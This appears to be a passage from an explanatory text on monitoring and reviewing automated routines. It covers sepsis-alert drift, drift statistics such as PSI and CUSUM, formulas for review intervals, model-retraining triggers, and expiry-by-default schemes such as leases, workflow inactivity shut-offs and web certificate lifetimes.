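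The relation can also change because a disease becomes rarer. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports on a model that flagged 62 per cent of hospital stays with sepsis and 12.4 per cent of those without it. Since only 3.3 per cent of stays involved sepsis, there were about six false alerts for every true one. If sepsis became half as common and the model flagged the same percentages of each group, there would be about twelve. The model would still distinguish the two groups equally well, but each alert would be about half as likely to be correct, so nurses would have less reason to act on it.

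Gradual changes can be hard to notice on a ward. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates how a sepsis model built on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 performed on patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on the earlier patients. A nurse would be unlikely to notice that change over eight or nine years.

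### The population stability index

The *population stability index* measures a change in inputs, or in a routine's outputs, without anyone needing to know the correct answers. Analysts divide cases into bands and compare the share of cases in each band now, *a*, with the share they expected from an earlier period, *e*:

PSI = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the hospital sorts patients by their risk score:

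| Band | Expected share, e | Actual share, a | a − e | ln(a / e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.054 |
| Medium risk | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.154 | 0.008 |
| High risk | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The products add up to about 0.10. No product is negative, because a − e and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one band cannot cancel a fall in another. If nothing changes, the index is zero.

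A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.10 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large change, which puts this hospital on the borderline. The rule doesn't account for the number of cases. With ten bands and 100 patients, the index averages about 0.09 even when nothing has changed. With 10,000 patients, it averages about 0.001, so a value of 0.05 would be clear evidence of a change. The index also can't be calculated if a band is empty, so analysts usually merge small bands.

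A high index also does not show whether the change does any harm. If the hospital has opened a new intensive care unit, it should expect more high-risk patients, and the alert may be more useful than before.

### CUSUM and the price of speed

When the hospital does know the correct answers, it can follow the error rate directly. One bad week may be bad luck, but several slightly bad weeks in a row suggest a real change. The *CUSUM* rule, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of the excess:

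S = max(0, previous S + x − target − k)

Here *x* is the error rate for the latest week and *target* is the rate the hospital accepts. The allowance *k* keeps small excesses over the target from adding to the running total. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a long run of good weeks from pushing the total below zero, which could hide a later problem.

Suppose the target is 0.10, the allowance k is 0.02 and the alarm sounds when S is above 0.10. The error rate then rises to 0.16 and stays there. Each week adds 0.16 − 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.04, so S goes from 0 to 0.04, then 0.08, then 0.12, and the alarm sounds in the third week. If the error rate rose only to 0.12, the allowance would cancel the whole excess, and only chance variation could set off the alarm.

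A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. If staff check 25 cases a week, the figures are as follows:

| Alarm sounds when S is above | Week of alarm if the error rate is 0.16 every week | Average wait for a false alarm if the true rate stays at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Third | About 16 weeks |
| 0.20 | Sixth | About 79 weeks |

Doubling the level doubles the delay but cuts the number of false alarms to about a fifth. The right choice depends on how much harm three more weeks of errors would do and how much work each false alarm causes. Checking more cases makes the trade-off easier. At 100 cases a week, the lower level would produce a false alarm only once in several years.

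### When the answers come late

CUSUM needs error rates, which may take a long time to arrive. If doctors need eight weeks to establish whether an alert was right, an alarm that would have sounded in week 3 sounds in week 11. A mortgage may take years to default, so Moody's had already rated the securities by the time it could compare its forecasts with the losses.

A routine can change the outcome used to check it. If an alert leads a nurse to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert may be recorded as false. Recorded diagnoses can also change while patients stay the same. The supplement by Finlayson and colleagues cites a study in which recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, when the United States introduced new codes and payment categories for sepsis. If a monitor had checked the alert against those codes, the alert would have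 appeared to begin missing most cases.

Hospitals can get earlier information by having experts promptly examine a random sample of cases, including some without alerts, since a sample of alerts alone cannot reveal missed patients. They can also watch quantities that are available at once. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists several, including the number of alerts, missing data and how often staff override the system. These signs are indirect. A rise in overrides, for example, could mean that the model has become worse or that the ward has become busier. If a system performs poorly, the review suggests responses ranging from recalibrating or retraining it to restricting or withdrawing it.

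### The sepsis alert of spring 2020

Epic sells electronic health records to more than half of American hospitals and supplies a model for predicting sepsis. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. According to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the score reflects the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. The University of Michigan's hospital sent an alert when the score reached 6.

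In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, the hospital switched the alerts off because nurses had reported that there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the problem to dataset shift. COVID-19 also causes fever, so fever became a much weaker sign of bacterial sepsis. The hospital's clinical AI committee made the decision, and its chair, Karandeep Singh, co-wrote the letter.

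Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted what the model had done at Michigan and in three other health systems. They lined up the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case, used a threshold of 6 throughout and allowed at most one alert per patient per day. Their totals for an average day in each week were:

| Week begins, days after first case | Share of patients with an alert | Alerts per day | Patients in hospital |
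|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 9% | 953 | 10,159 |
| −14 | 10% | 956 | 10,001 |
| −7 | 9% | 894 | 10,189 |
| 0 | 9% | 921 | 9,830 |
| 7 | 11% | 911 | 8,593 |
| 14 | 15% | 1,042 | 6,861 |
| 21 | 21% | 1,363 | 6,634 |
| 28 | 23% | 1,478 | 6,475 |
| 35 | 23% | 1,504 | 6,536 |

Between the weeks beginning on days −21 and 21, the number of patients fell by 35 per cent and the number of alerts rose by 43 per cent. In the week beginning on day 7, the number of alerts was ordinary, but the share of patients with an alert was already higher than in any of the eight weeks before the first case. Someone who watched only the number of alerts would have noticed the change a week later.

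The CUSUM rule would not have been faster than the nurses. With a target share of 0.09, the same allowance of 0.02 and an alarm above 0.10, S reaches 0.04 in the week beginning on day 14 and 0.14 a week later. The alarm would have sounded at the end of the fourth week, after Michigan had already acted. A more sensitive setting could have raised the alarm a week earlier, but with more false alarms in normal times. Nurses are well placed to notice a sudden rise in alerts, so statistical monitoring is more useful when the change is slow.

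Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and these counts do not establish that it had fallen. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more likely to need an alert. If none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9 to about 14 per cent. The other 7 points or so came from additional alerts, some of which may have been correct. The paper by Wong and colleagues is therefore more cautious about dataset shift than the earlier letter, although Singh is an author of both.

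They add that even correct alerts might not have been appropriate, because many hospitals' procedures after a sepsis alert assume a bacterial infection. If so, a condition for running the alert had lapsed, and a review of the score's accuracy alone would not have detected it.

The alert may also have been weak from the start. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an independent test of the Epic model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before anyone outside the company evaluated it. Clinicians saw one patient at a time, so they could not judge its overall performance. Drift statistics would not have revealed the problem either, because they compare a model with its own past, and a model that has always been poor looks stable.

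### How hospitals monitor their models now

Hospitals now have many more such models to watch. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81 per cent of American hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. Seventy per cent used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, a category that includes sepsis alerts.

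The best national figures on monitoring are a year older. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 79 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated or monitored at least some models after introducing them, but only 58 per cent did so for all or most of them. A further 18 per cent answered "don't know", so very few reported no monitoring. The survey went to the person at each hospital who knew most about its health IT, so it is worrying that almost a fifth could not say whether anyone was checking the models. About half of hospitals responded, and those that did may be better organised than the rest.

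Other recent work is bleaker. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, asserts without figures of its own that most clinical AI tools in use "are never systematically re-evaluated". Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts, mostly clinicians, computer scientists or specialists in medical information systems, for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. Nearly all the model failures the experts described were discovered by chance or through an improvised check. One expert had worked at an institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

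The survey and the interviews may both be accurate, because even minimal checking can count as "monitoring". The chief medical information officer of a large academic hospital told Owens and colleagues that the hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and that it had begun by asking people to check each model once a year. A hospital that did only this could truthfully report in the survey that it monitored all its models. The researchers interviewed a small group, chosen partly through personal contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of how monitoring goes wrong than of how often it does.

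Assigning responsibility is a particular weakness. Chang and colleagues found that 74 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI made more than one group accountable for evaluating it, most often a special committee or the heads of departments. They compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check a model. But Leveson warns that when several people control the same process, each may assume that another is doing the job. Owens and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which several professions help run a model but none takes responsibility for maintaining it. They suspect that some institutions prefer not to know about harm, since the law does not always hold them liable for harm they were unaware of.

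Even careful monitoring can fail to check whether a routine is still needed. One specialist described a team that tracks changes in its models' predictions, which "always" drift, partly because people get more done on Mondays than on Fridays. When a measurement crosses a threshold, the team tries retraining the model on newer data. This may well restore the model's accuracy, but nobody has to ask whether the hospital still needs it. In the imaginary hospital's record, the audit of what the alert adds would prompt staff to ask.

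### What statistics cannot see

A justifying condition can lapse without any change in the data. Suppose a legislature repeals a rule that reduced a benefit for people with savings, but an agency's program keeps applying it. Claimants have the same savings as before, so the population stability index stays near zero. The program still calculates the reduction correctly under the old specification, so the error rate measured against that specification is also zero. The agency may first learn of the problem from a claimant who has read the new law. It would do better to record which provision each calculation depends on and have its lawyers send a notice when one changes. Some laws require public bodies to keep inventories of their automated systems, but the lawyers could not work out whom to notify from a list of systems alone.

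A change of purpose can be just as hard to notice. If managers at the imaginary hospital began using the number of sepsis alerts to decide how many nurses each ward should have, the scores and the patients would be the same as before. But the people who approved the alert had judged only whether it was good enough to send a nurse to a bedside, not whether it measured a ward's workload. A reviewer could at least spot the difference by checking the purpose stated in the record.

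A routine may also depend on a human step that someone later removes, as with the second controller at the Swiss centre. Software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist is a current example. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals have traditionally found mistakes by auditing discrepancies in radiologists' reports, which they can't do once radiologists no longer read these X-rays. Recorded errors might then fall because nobody is looking for them. The article suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software calls normal. It says ordinary incident reports are unlikely to reveal these mistakes, because people seldom report problems with medical devices.

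## How often to review

Some lapses never show up in the data, so they may go unnoticed until the next scheduled review. More frequent reviews catch these lapses sooner but take more staff time. Engineers who inspect equipment face the same trade-off, and their basic formula for it needs only school algebra.

### The square-root rule

The formula uses four quantities:

- K is the cost of one review.
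- λ (lambda) is the average number of times a year that a justifying condition lapses.
- c is the harm that a lapsed routine does in a year.
- T is the interval between reviews, in years.

An organisation that reviews a routine every T years pays K/T a year for reviews. A lapse can come at any point between two reviews, so on average it lasts T/2 before the next one and does cT/2 of harm. With λ lapses a year, the total is:

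Cost per year ≈ K/T + λcT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Multiplied together, the two terms always make Kλc/2, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting K/T equal to λcT/2 gives:

Best T = √(2K/(λc))

Suppose a review costs $2,000, a condition lapses once every two years on average (λ = 0.5), and running the routine after a lapse does $100,000 of harm a year. The best interval between reviews is √(4,000/50,000) = 0.283 years, or about 3.4 months.

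| Interval | Reviews per year cost | Harm per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $24,000 | $2,100 | $26,100 |
| 3.4 months | $7,100 | $7,100 | $14,100 |
| 6 months | $4,000 | $12,500 | $16,500 |
| 12 months | $2,000 | $25,000 | $27,000 |

The formula assumes that λT is small, so that a lapse between one review and the next is unlikely. When λT is larger, the formula overstates the harm, because a lapsed routine cannot lapse again until someone corrects it. At 3.4 months, λT is 0.14, and an exact calculation gives a best interval of 3.3 to 3.6 months, depending on whether the first lapse ends the routine or someone corrects it and lets it continue. At 12 months, λT is 0.5, and the true harm is about $21,300 rather than $25,000.

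Barlow, Hunter and Proschan developed the standard inspection model in the 1960s. It assumes that only an inspection can reveal a failure, and that inspections are instantaneous, harmless and never wrong (Kaio and Osaki, *Inspection policies*, 1988). The textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* uses the same small-λT approximation to derive the average wait of T/2 and the best interval.

When the lapse rate changes over time, Kaio and Osaki's version of the model makes the number of inspections per year proportional to the square root of the current rate. If a benefit calculation becomes four times as likely to lapse while a legislature is rewriting the law behind it, the agency should halve the interval between reviews. In one of their examples, a machine lasts 200 time units on average and becomes more likely to fail with age. The best schedule puts the first inspection at 123 units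 and the next three after gaps of 77, 70 and 67. Schedules from three simpler methods cost at most half a per cent more, so Kaio and Osaki advise using whichever method is convenient.

### Reviews that miss things

Now suppose that each review finds an existing lapse with probability p, independently of earlier reviews. Finding a lapse then takes 1/p reviews on average. The first comes T/2 after the lapse, and the rest follow at intervals of T, so the average lapsed time is:

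T/2 + (1/p − 1)T = T(1/p − 1/2)

The best interval becomes √(K/(λc(1/p − 1/2))), a correction that Kaio and Osaki also derive. If p is 0.5 in the earlier example, the interval falls to about 2 months and the yearly cost rises to $24,500. Improving reviews can therefore be worth more than adding extra ones, since the organisation could pay up to $6,000 per review, three times the original price, for reviews that never missed anything and be no worse off.

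The independence of reviews is doubtful if the same person works through the same checklist every time. Suppose the reviewer always spots half of the possible lapses and never spots the other half. Each review still catches half of all new lapses, so p appears to be 0.5. But if the reviewer misses a lapse in one review, later reviews will miss it too. Reviews therefore help only with the lapses the reviewer can spot, which occur 0.25 times a year, and the best interval is 4.8 months instead of 2.

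Reviewing every 2 months would raise the yearly cost of reviews from $5,000 to about $12,200. The reviewer would find visible lapses sooner, preventing about $3,000 of harm, but would not find any more lapses than before. Each invisible lapse would continue to do $100,000 of harm a year until somebody else noticed it. A second reviewer with different knowledge would help much more. Moody's committees already voted on every security, so voting more often would hardly have helped while nobody put lending standards on the agenda.

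An organisation can look for this problem by checking how old lapses are when reviewers find them. If misses were independent and p were 0.5, reviewers would find a quarter of lapses at the second review and an eighth at the third. If reviewers find only recent lapses, while older ones are discovered through complaints, the reviewers probably have a blind spot.

### Stopping a useful routine by mistake

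Reviewers can also stop a routine that should have continued. If this happens in a fraction q of reviews and costs W each time, a review effectively costs K + qW. If reviewers make this mistake once in 50 reviews and each mistake costs $50,000, the $2,000 review effectively costs $3,000, and the best interval lengthens from 3.4 to 4.2 months.

Kaio and Osaki analyse inspections that can miss a failure or raise a false alarm. They find that the wait before the first inspection should be longer than the waits between later ones, because the system is known to work at the start but may already have failed unnoticed when an imperfect inspection ends. In their model, a false alarm ends the system's use. *Minimum-Cost Checking Using Imperfect Information* instead assigns a fixed cost to a false alarm and lets checking continue, which is closer to the case of a routine that staff can easily restart.

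### Tiers of risk

The best review interval varies much less between routines than the harm they can do. If a review costs $2,000, a weekly sales report with λ = 0.1 and c = $10,000 needs one every two years, while a hospital alert with λ = 0.5 and c = $1 million needs one about once a month. The alert's expected harm, λc, is 500 times the report's, but its interval is about 1/22 as long.

Moderate errors in the interval also add fairly little loss. An interval *k* times the best one produces (k + 1/k)/2 times the minimum loss, so reviewing half or twice as often as ideal adds 25 per cent. An organisation could therefore sort its routines into monthly, quarterly and yearly tiers. For any routine whose best interval lies between two weeks and two years, the right tier would add at most 25 per cent to the minimum loss.

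### Adding triggers to the calendar

If a trigger promptly catches some lapses, scheduled reviews need to catch only the rest. Suppose a trigger catches three-quarters of the lapses in the first example. That leaves 0.125 lapses a year, which doubles the best interval to 6.8 months and halves the combined cost of scheduled reviews and undetected lapses, from $14,100 to $7,100 a year. The saving would pay for about three false alarms a year, if each led to a $2,000 review and the trigger itself cost little to run. But if the trigger broke without anyone noticing, the longer interval would leave the organisation worse off than if it had never had a trigger. Reviewers should therefore test the trigger at each scheduled review.

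A triggered review should reset the date of the next scheduled review only if it covers every justifying condition. If an analyst looks into a rise in sepsis alerts and checks nothing else, the hospital still needs its full review on the original date.

### Experiments with dates and triggers

Machine-learning engineers have to decide when to retrain a model on newer data, so they have directly compared retraining on set dates with retraining when a trigger occurs. Their experiments can show only which method handles drift better, because retraining does not test whether anyone still needs the model.

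Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, ran 3,933 simulations in which each policy could retrain only a limited number of times. One policy spread its retrainings evenly, one retrained when recent errors passed a threshold, and one used ADWIN, a statistical test for a change in the error rate. For models that stayed fixed between retrainings, accuracy on artificial data after the drift began was:

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Conditions alternate |
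|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The triggers' lead under alternating conditions was not statistically significant. Under other conditions they did worse, mainly because their retrainings were badly timed or went unused. The threshold policy retrained at an error rate of 27 per cent, close to the normal rate of about 24 per cent, so chance variation often set it off. When retraining was quick, it retrained 11.7 times on average before the change and never after it. ADWIN retrained too little, using only 30 per cent of its allowance under gradual change.

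Dasari had tuned both triggers beforehand, so carelessness alone does not explain their poor performance. But the strict limit on retraining makes false alarms unusually damaging, and most organisations could carry out an extra review after a false alarm. The simulations also supplied correct answers immediately, and Dasari expects the triggers to perform even worse when answers arrive late.

Retraining also took time, and the system could not start a new retraining until the last had finished. When each retraining took 520 steps but was scheduled every 500, the system skipped every other one. Similarly, an organization whose quarterly review takes four months would miss every other review.

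Triggers did better at the Dutch bank ING. In *Prepared for the Unknown*, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) studied models that forecast processor and memory use on eight machines. When models were retrained after detected drift, they needed 50 to 67 per cent fewer retrainings than on a monthly schedule. Forecast error rose or fell by less than 7 per cent for 15 of the 16 data series. It rose by 19 per cent for the other, which tracked memory use on a machine with short, sudden changes. After each detection, the detector was inactive while it collected new data, so it could miss the next change. The researchers suggest keeping the monthly schedule for volatile machines and using triggers for the rest.

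The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Triggers save money when little is going wrong, but organisations need them most when change is doing harm. Most of ING's models stayed fairly accurate without retraining, so skipping some retraining did little harm, whereas Dasari's untouched models fell to roughly chance on the artificial data. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a similar pattern in one study. Its monitoring loop was cheaper than periodic retraining where change did no harm, but reacted late where change made the model worse.

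A large reduction in computing time can also mean little. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, tested a learned policy that used 88 per cent less computing time on updates than a fixed schedule. Under either policy, the model predicted flight delays with a balanced accuracy of about 51 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

Drift alone also doesn't show whether a response is worthwhile. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add the cost of retraining to the cost of errors, much as the square-root rule does for reviews. Their method forecasts how the old model and a new one would perform, and retrains if that lowers a cautious estimate of the total cost. It had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets. On electricity prices, the drift detector ADWIN retrained about once whether the retraining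 cost was low or high. With perfect foresight, the best policy retrained 5.6 times on average when the cost was low and never when it was high. The method still worked well when given the wrong cost ratio, which is reassuring for anyone who has to guess K and c.

The right frequency also depends on the field, so a retailer's schedule is a poor guide for a hospital. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten kinds of model on sales data from Walmart and a group of online sellers. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by 75 per cent with little loss of accuracy. A follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), found that less frequent retraining also made forecasts more stable. But demand in Zanotti's data was steady. In medicine, *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical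 prediction models* found that frequent recalibration worked best.

Some reviews are done because a better replacement may exist. Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenger*, consider a lender whose existing model cannot use a new source of data. A challenger model can use it but has few examples to learn from at first. At each evaluation the lender can switch to the challenger, discard it or wait. In a credit-scoring test, a rule based only on current results sometimes discarded good challengers because early estimates were noisy. A rule that also projected the challenger's improvement was more stable. Because waiting has disadvantages too, a challenger that improves slowly may not be worth evaluating further, even if it would eventually outperform the existing model.

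### The case for a fixed annual date

Many organisations review everything once a year. The best argument for this is that they rarely know λ or c. They could estimate λ by counting past lapses: 12 lapses among 40 similar routines over three years would give 12/120, or 0.1 per routine per year. But this counts only the lapses that somebody found, so poor reviews make reviewing look less necessary than it is. If reviewers miss half the lapses, the estimate is half the true rate and the formula gives too long an interval.

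Fixed dates also let staff plan ahead, and they are easy to enforce. An auditor can see at once whether a review due on 1 June took place, but would struggle to prove that an owner who wanted fewer reviews had set λ too low.

Engineering research partly supports regular intervals. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) cites studies of single components in which regular inspections, or inspections triggered by a fixed risk threshold, cost about as much as fully optimised plans. But the right interval depends on the structure and need not be a year. In the worked example, yearly reviews cost nearly twice as much as the best schedule.

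A sensible compromise is to review routines every year by default, and more often if they could do serious harm. The shorter interval can be set without knowing λ. If a review is sure to find a lapse, the lapse can last no longer than T and do no more than cT of harm. An organisation that could accept a loss of at most $25,000 from a routine with c = $100,000 a year would have to review it at least every three months, however rare it believed lapses to be. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a more formal method for when the failure probability is unknown, which is to choose the schedule with the lowest worst-case expected cost. Where a law sets a maximum interval, these calculations can only justify reviewing more often.

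## Routines that stop unless someone renews them

When an organisation forgets a scheduled review, the routine usually keeps running. Under expiry by default, the routine instead has a limited term, and its owner gets a warning shortly before the term ends. The routine then stops unless it passes a renewal test, which may require a click, a payment, a sign of recent use or a fresh check of the facts.

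How useful this arrangement is depends mostly on the renewal test, because some tests make it easy to renew a routine that has lost its purpose or hard to renew one that people still need.

### Leases between computers

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) developed a strict form of expiry for computers that share files. Each computer keeps local copies of files from a central server because they are quicker to read. To keep the copies accurate, the server delays any change to a file until every computer with a copy has approved the change and discarded its copy. But if one of those computers has crashed, its approval never arrives, and nobody can change the file.

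A *lease* solves this by putting a time limit on each computer's right to hold up changes. In Gray and Cheriton's example, a workstation fetches a typesetting program with a lease of 10 seconds. If the user runs the program again after 5 seconds, the workstation uses its own copy without contacting the server. After 10 seconds, it has to renew the lease before running the program, and it receives the new version if the program has changed. If someone installs a new version while the workstation is unreachable, the server waits for the rest of the 10 seconds and then makes the change, whether the workstation has crashed or only lost its connection.

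Shorter leases need more renewals. If a computer reads a file R times a second and the lease lasts t seconds, one renewal covers 1 + Rt reads on average. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second on their own system, so a 10-second lease covers 9.6 reads and cuts checking traffic to about 10 per cent of what it would be with a check at every read. A 30-second lease would cut it to about 4 per cent, but the server might wait three times as long for a crashed computer. They favoured about 10 seconds, which kept the server's total traffic within 5 per cent of its level with leases that never expired. Their measurements came from a single computer compiling software, so the best term could differ elsewhere.

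Expiry also lets the server withdraw a right without contacting each computer that holds it. For programs that many computers share, Gray and Cheriton suggest renewing everyone's leases with one regular broadcast. When someone wants to change a program, the server leaves that program out of the next broadcast and waits for the old leases to end.

The scheme depends on reasonably accurate clocks. A workstation with a slow clock may keep using a lease after the server treats it as expired, whereas a fast clock only causes unnecessary renewals. A workstation should therefore subtract an allowance for clock error and message delay from the lease term, so that it stops using the lease slightly early.

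The renewal test is the right one for accuracy, because using a local copy is justified when it matches the original, and the server checks this at every renewal. The test does not check whether anyone needs the file. Gray and Cheriton note that a computer can renew its leases before they expire, to save its user a wait, and that an idle computer will then keep renewing leases on files nobody is reading.

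### Switching off what looks idle

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, uses activity to judge whether scheduled *workflows*, such as nightly tests, are still needed. According to GitHub's *Disabling and enabling a workflow*, a scheduled workflow in a public repository (a project's shared collection of files) stops automatically after 60 days without activity in that repository. GitHub says this prevents unnecessary runs. If someone copies a public repository, the scheduled workflows in the copy start switched off. Stopping a workflow deletes nothing, and the owner can switch it back on with a click.

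Microsoft's Power Automate lets office workers build automations called *flows*. iTeach MSU's *Auto shut-off of flows* (2024) reported that the service turned off flows after 90 days without a run and emailed owners a warning with 30 days' notice. According to C# Corner's *Alert! Your Flow Has Been Turned Off*, the notice comes after 90 idle days and the shut-off 30 days later, so a flow may sit idle for about four months before it is turned off.

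The rule applies only to some plans. An answer to Rekamanon's question *How can I prevent infrequently run flows from being automatically disabled?* listed the free, trial, community and Microsoft 365 plans as affected, and dedicated licences as exempt. Microsoft recommends that businesses buy a standalone licence so that inactivity does not turn off their flows. Payment is thus another way to renew a flow. It shows that somebody once thought the flow worth paying for, but the flow can keep running after people have forgotten both it and the subscription.

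Microsoft's *Power Automate licensing FAQ* describes a separate rule for flows whose owner leaves the organisation. The flow runs more slowly, its owners get a notice, and it stops after 14 days unless someone transfers it to a new owner or buys it a licence of its own. This is a sensible response to programs that outlast everyone who understands them, because a transfer gives the organisation somebody to ask about the flow, although the new owner doesn't have to justify it.

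GitHub's rule and Power Automate's 90-day rule can treat the same routine in opposite ways:

| Routine | Under GitHub's rule | Under Power Automate's 90-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly tests of a finished program that nobody edits | Stops | Continues |
| Yearly reminder in a project that people edit every week | Continues | Stops |
| Nightly report that nobody reads, in the same busy project | Continues | Continues |

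In *Prevent scheduled GitHub Actions from becoming disabled*, a maintainer of several packages for the programming language Julia asks how to keep the packages' nightly tests running. Some of the packages go months without maintenance, but other people still use them. Tests can be especially valuable for such packages because they may reveal that a change in another program has broken a package nobody is monitoring.

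Power Automate users have complained about losing flows that, like the yearly reminder, run only once a year, and Shrivastava (2021) made a video for people whose flows normally go more than 90 days between runs. These complaints show that the rules stop some routines people need, but not how often this happens, because someone whose obsolete flow has stopped has no reason to write to a forum.

Nobody complains about the unread report, and neither rule would ever stop it. Similarly, Ariane 4's alignment function ran on every launch, so a test of recent use would have renewed it every time.

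### Renewal without a person

Users who object to these rules have automated the renewal. A *commit* is a saved change to a repository, but it can be empty, with no files changed. Keepalive Workflow, published by the developer gautamkrishnar, makes dummy commits so that GitHub does not suspend a schedule for inactivity. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub Workflow Immortality* lists a more direct tool, which turns disabled workflows back on across all of a user's repositories.

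Power Automate users have built similar devices from flows. iTeach MSU describes one flow that finds stopped flows and turns them back on, and another that turns flows off and on again every 30 days to reset the timer. A user who replied to Shrivastava pointed out that the first method would not suit approval workflows, because a flow has to stop before it can be restarted.

These tools defeat the purpose of the test, because an empty commit made by a program doesn't show that a person is still involved. The workaround also tends to have no expiry date. The Julia maintainer considered running a separate program every 59 days to create activity. That program and the routine it kept active could both continue long after the last user had abandoned the packages.

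Still, many of these users have a good reason to want an exemption but no way to state it under the rules. An operator could let the owner of a yearly flow record its purpose and claim a 13-month term. The owner might write something careless, but a later reviewer would have a purpose to check, which an empty commit does not provide. Another GitHub add-on uses the deadline more constructively by making the workflow fail on purpose shortly before the shut-off, so that the owner notices and can decide whether to keep it.

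### Certificates for websites

Renewal of a web certificate can be automatic and still involve a real check. A certificate is a digital document that helps a browser confirm that it has reached the real site and not an impostor. Before issuing one, a certificate authority, which may be a company or a charity, checks that the applicant controls the site's domain name. Once the certificate expires, browsers warn visitors or refuse to connect.

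The CA/Browser Forum (2026), a voluntary group of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the longest permitted term:

| Date of issue | Maximum term |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 to 14 March 2027 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 to 14 March 2029 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which introduced this timetable, argues that a certificate records facts as they stood when the issuer checked them, and that those facts become less reliable with time. If a domain changes hands, for example, the previous owner may still hold a valid certificate and could use it to impersonate the new owner's site. Issuers can revoke certificates early, but this often fails because several parties have to act and browsers cannot always check a certificate's status promptly. Expiry is much more dependable because a browser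 only has to compare a date with its clock. Shorter terms also limit the damage from certificates issued by mistake and make it easier to replace a cryptographic method that turns out to be weak.

The same ballot also cuts the time for which an issuer may reuse proof that an applicant controls a domain, from 398 days to 10 by March 2029. Otherwise, an issuer could renew a 47-day certificate eight times using one check, and more frequent renewals would achieve little. The maximum age of the check behind a certificate that a browser accepts will fall from 796 days under the old limits (398 days of reuse plus a 398-day certificate) to 57 days under the final limits (10 days of reuse plus a 47-day certificate).

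Twenty-five issuers voted for the ballot, none voted against and five abstained. All four browser makers that voted were in favour. The Taiwanese issuer TWCA abstained, and the security researcher Helme reproduces its statement. TWCA agreed that shorter terms reduce risk but thought that going from 100 days to 47 was too drastic, because nobody could show users how risky 100 days would be. It also feared that sites unable to automate their renewals might give up encrypted connections. TWCA has a point about the number, because the ballot's arguments support shorter terms in general but don't show that 47 days is better than 100.

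Short terms are easier to justify when renewal takes little effort. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, has offered 90-day certificates since 2015. Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that 90 days was short enough to encourage automation but long enough to allow renewal by hand when few people had suitable software. Automation is now much more common. The default term will fall to 64 days on 10 February 2027, according to Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026), and the organisation plans to reduce it to 45 days a year later. Subscribers can already choose a 6-day term.

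Like a keepalive commit, automatic certificate renewal involves no human decision, but the issuer requires recent proof that the applicant controls the domain, the fact that justifies the certificate. If the applicant has lost the domain, renewal should fail. A machine can safely handle renewal when it can check the justifying condition. But nobody checks whether the website still has a use, so an abandoned site can keep renewing its certificate for as long as its server and domain registration last.

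Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* describes plans for an easier check, in which the applicant adds an entry to the domain's public records once and the issuer can rely on it at each renewal. This should work well as long as the entry is removed when the domain changes hands. Otherwise, the previous owner might still pass the check.

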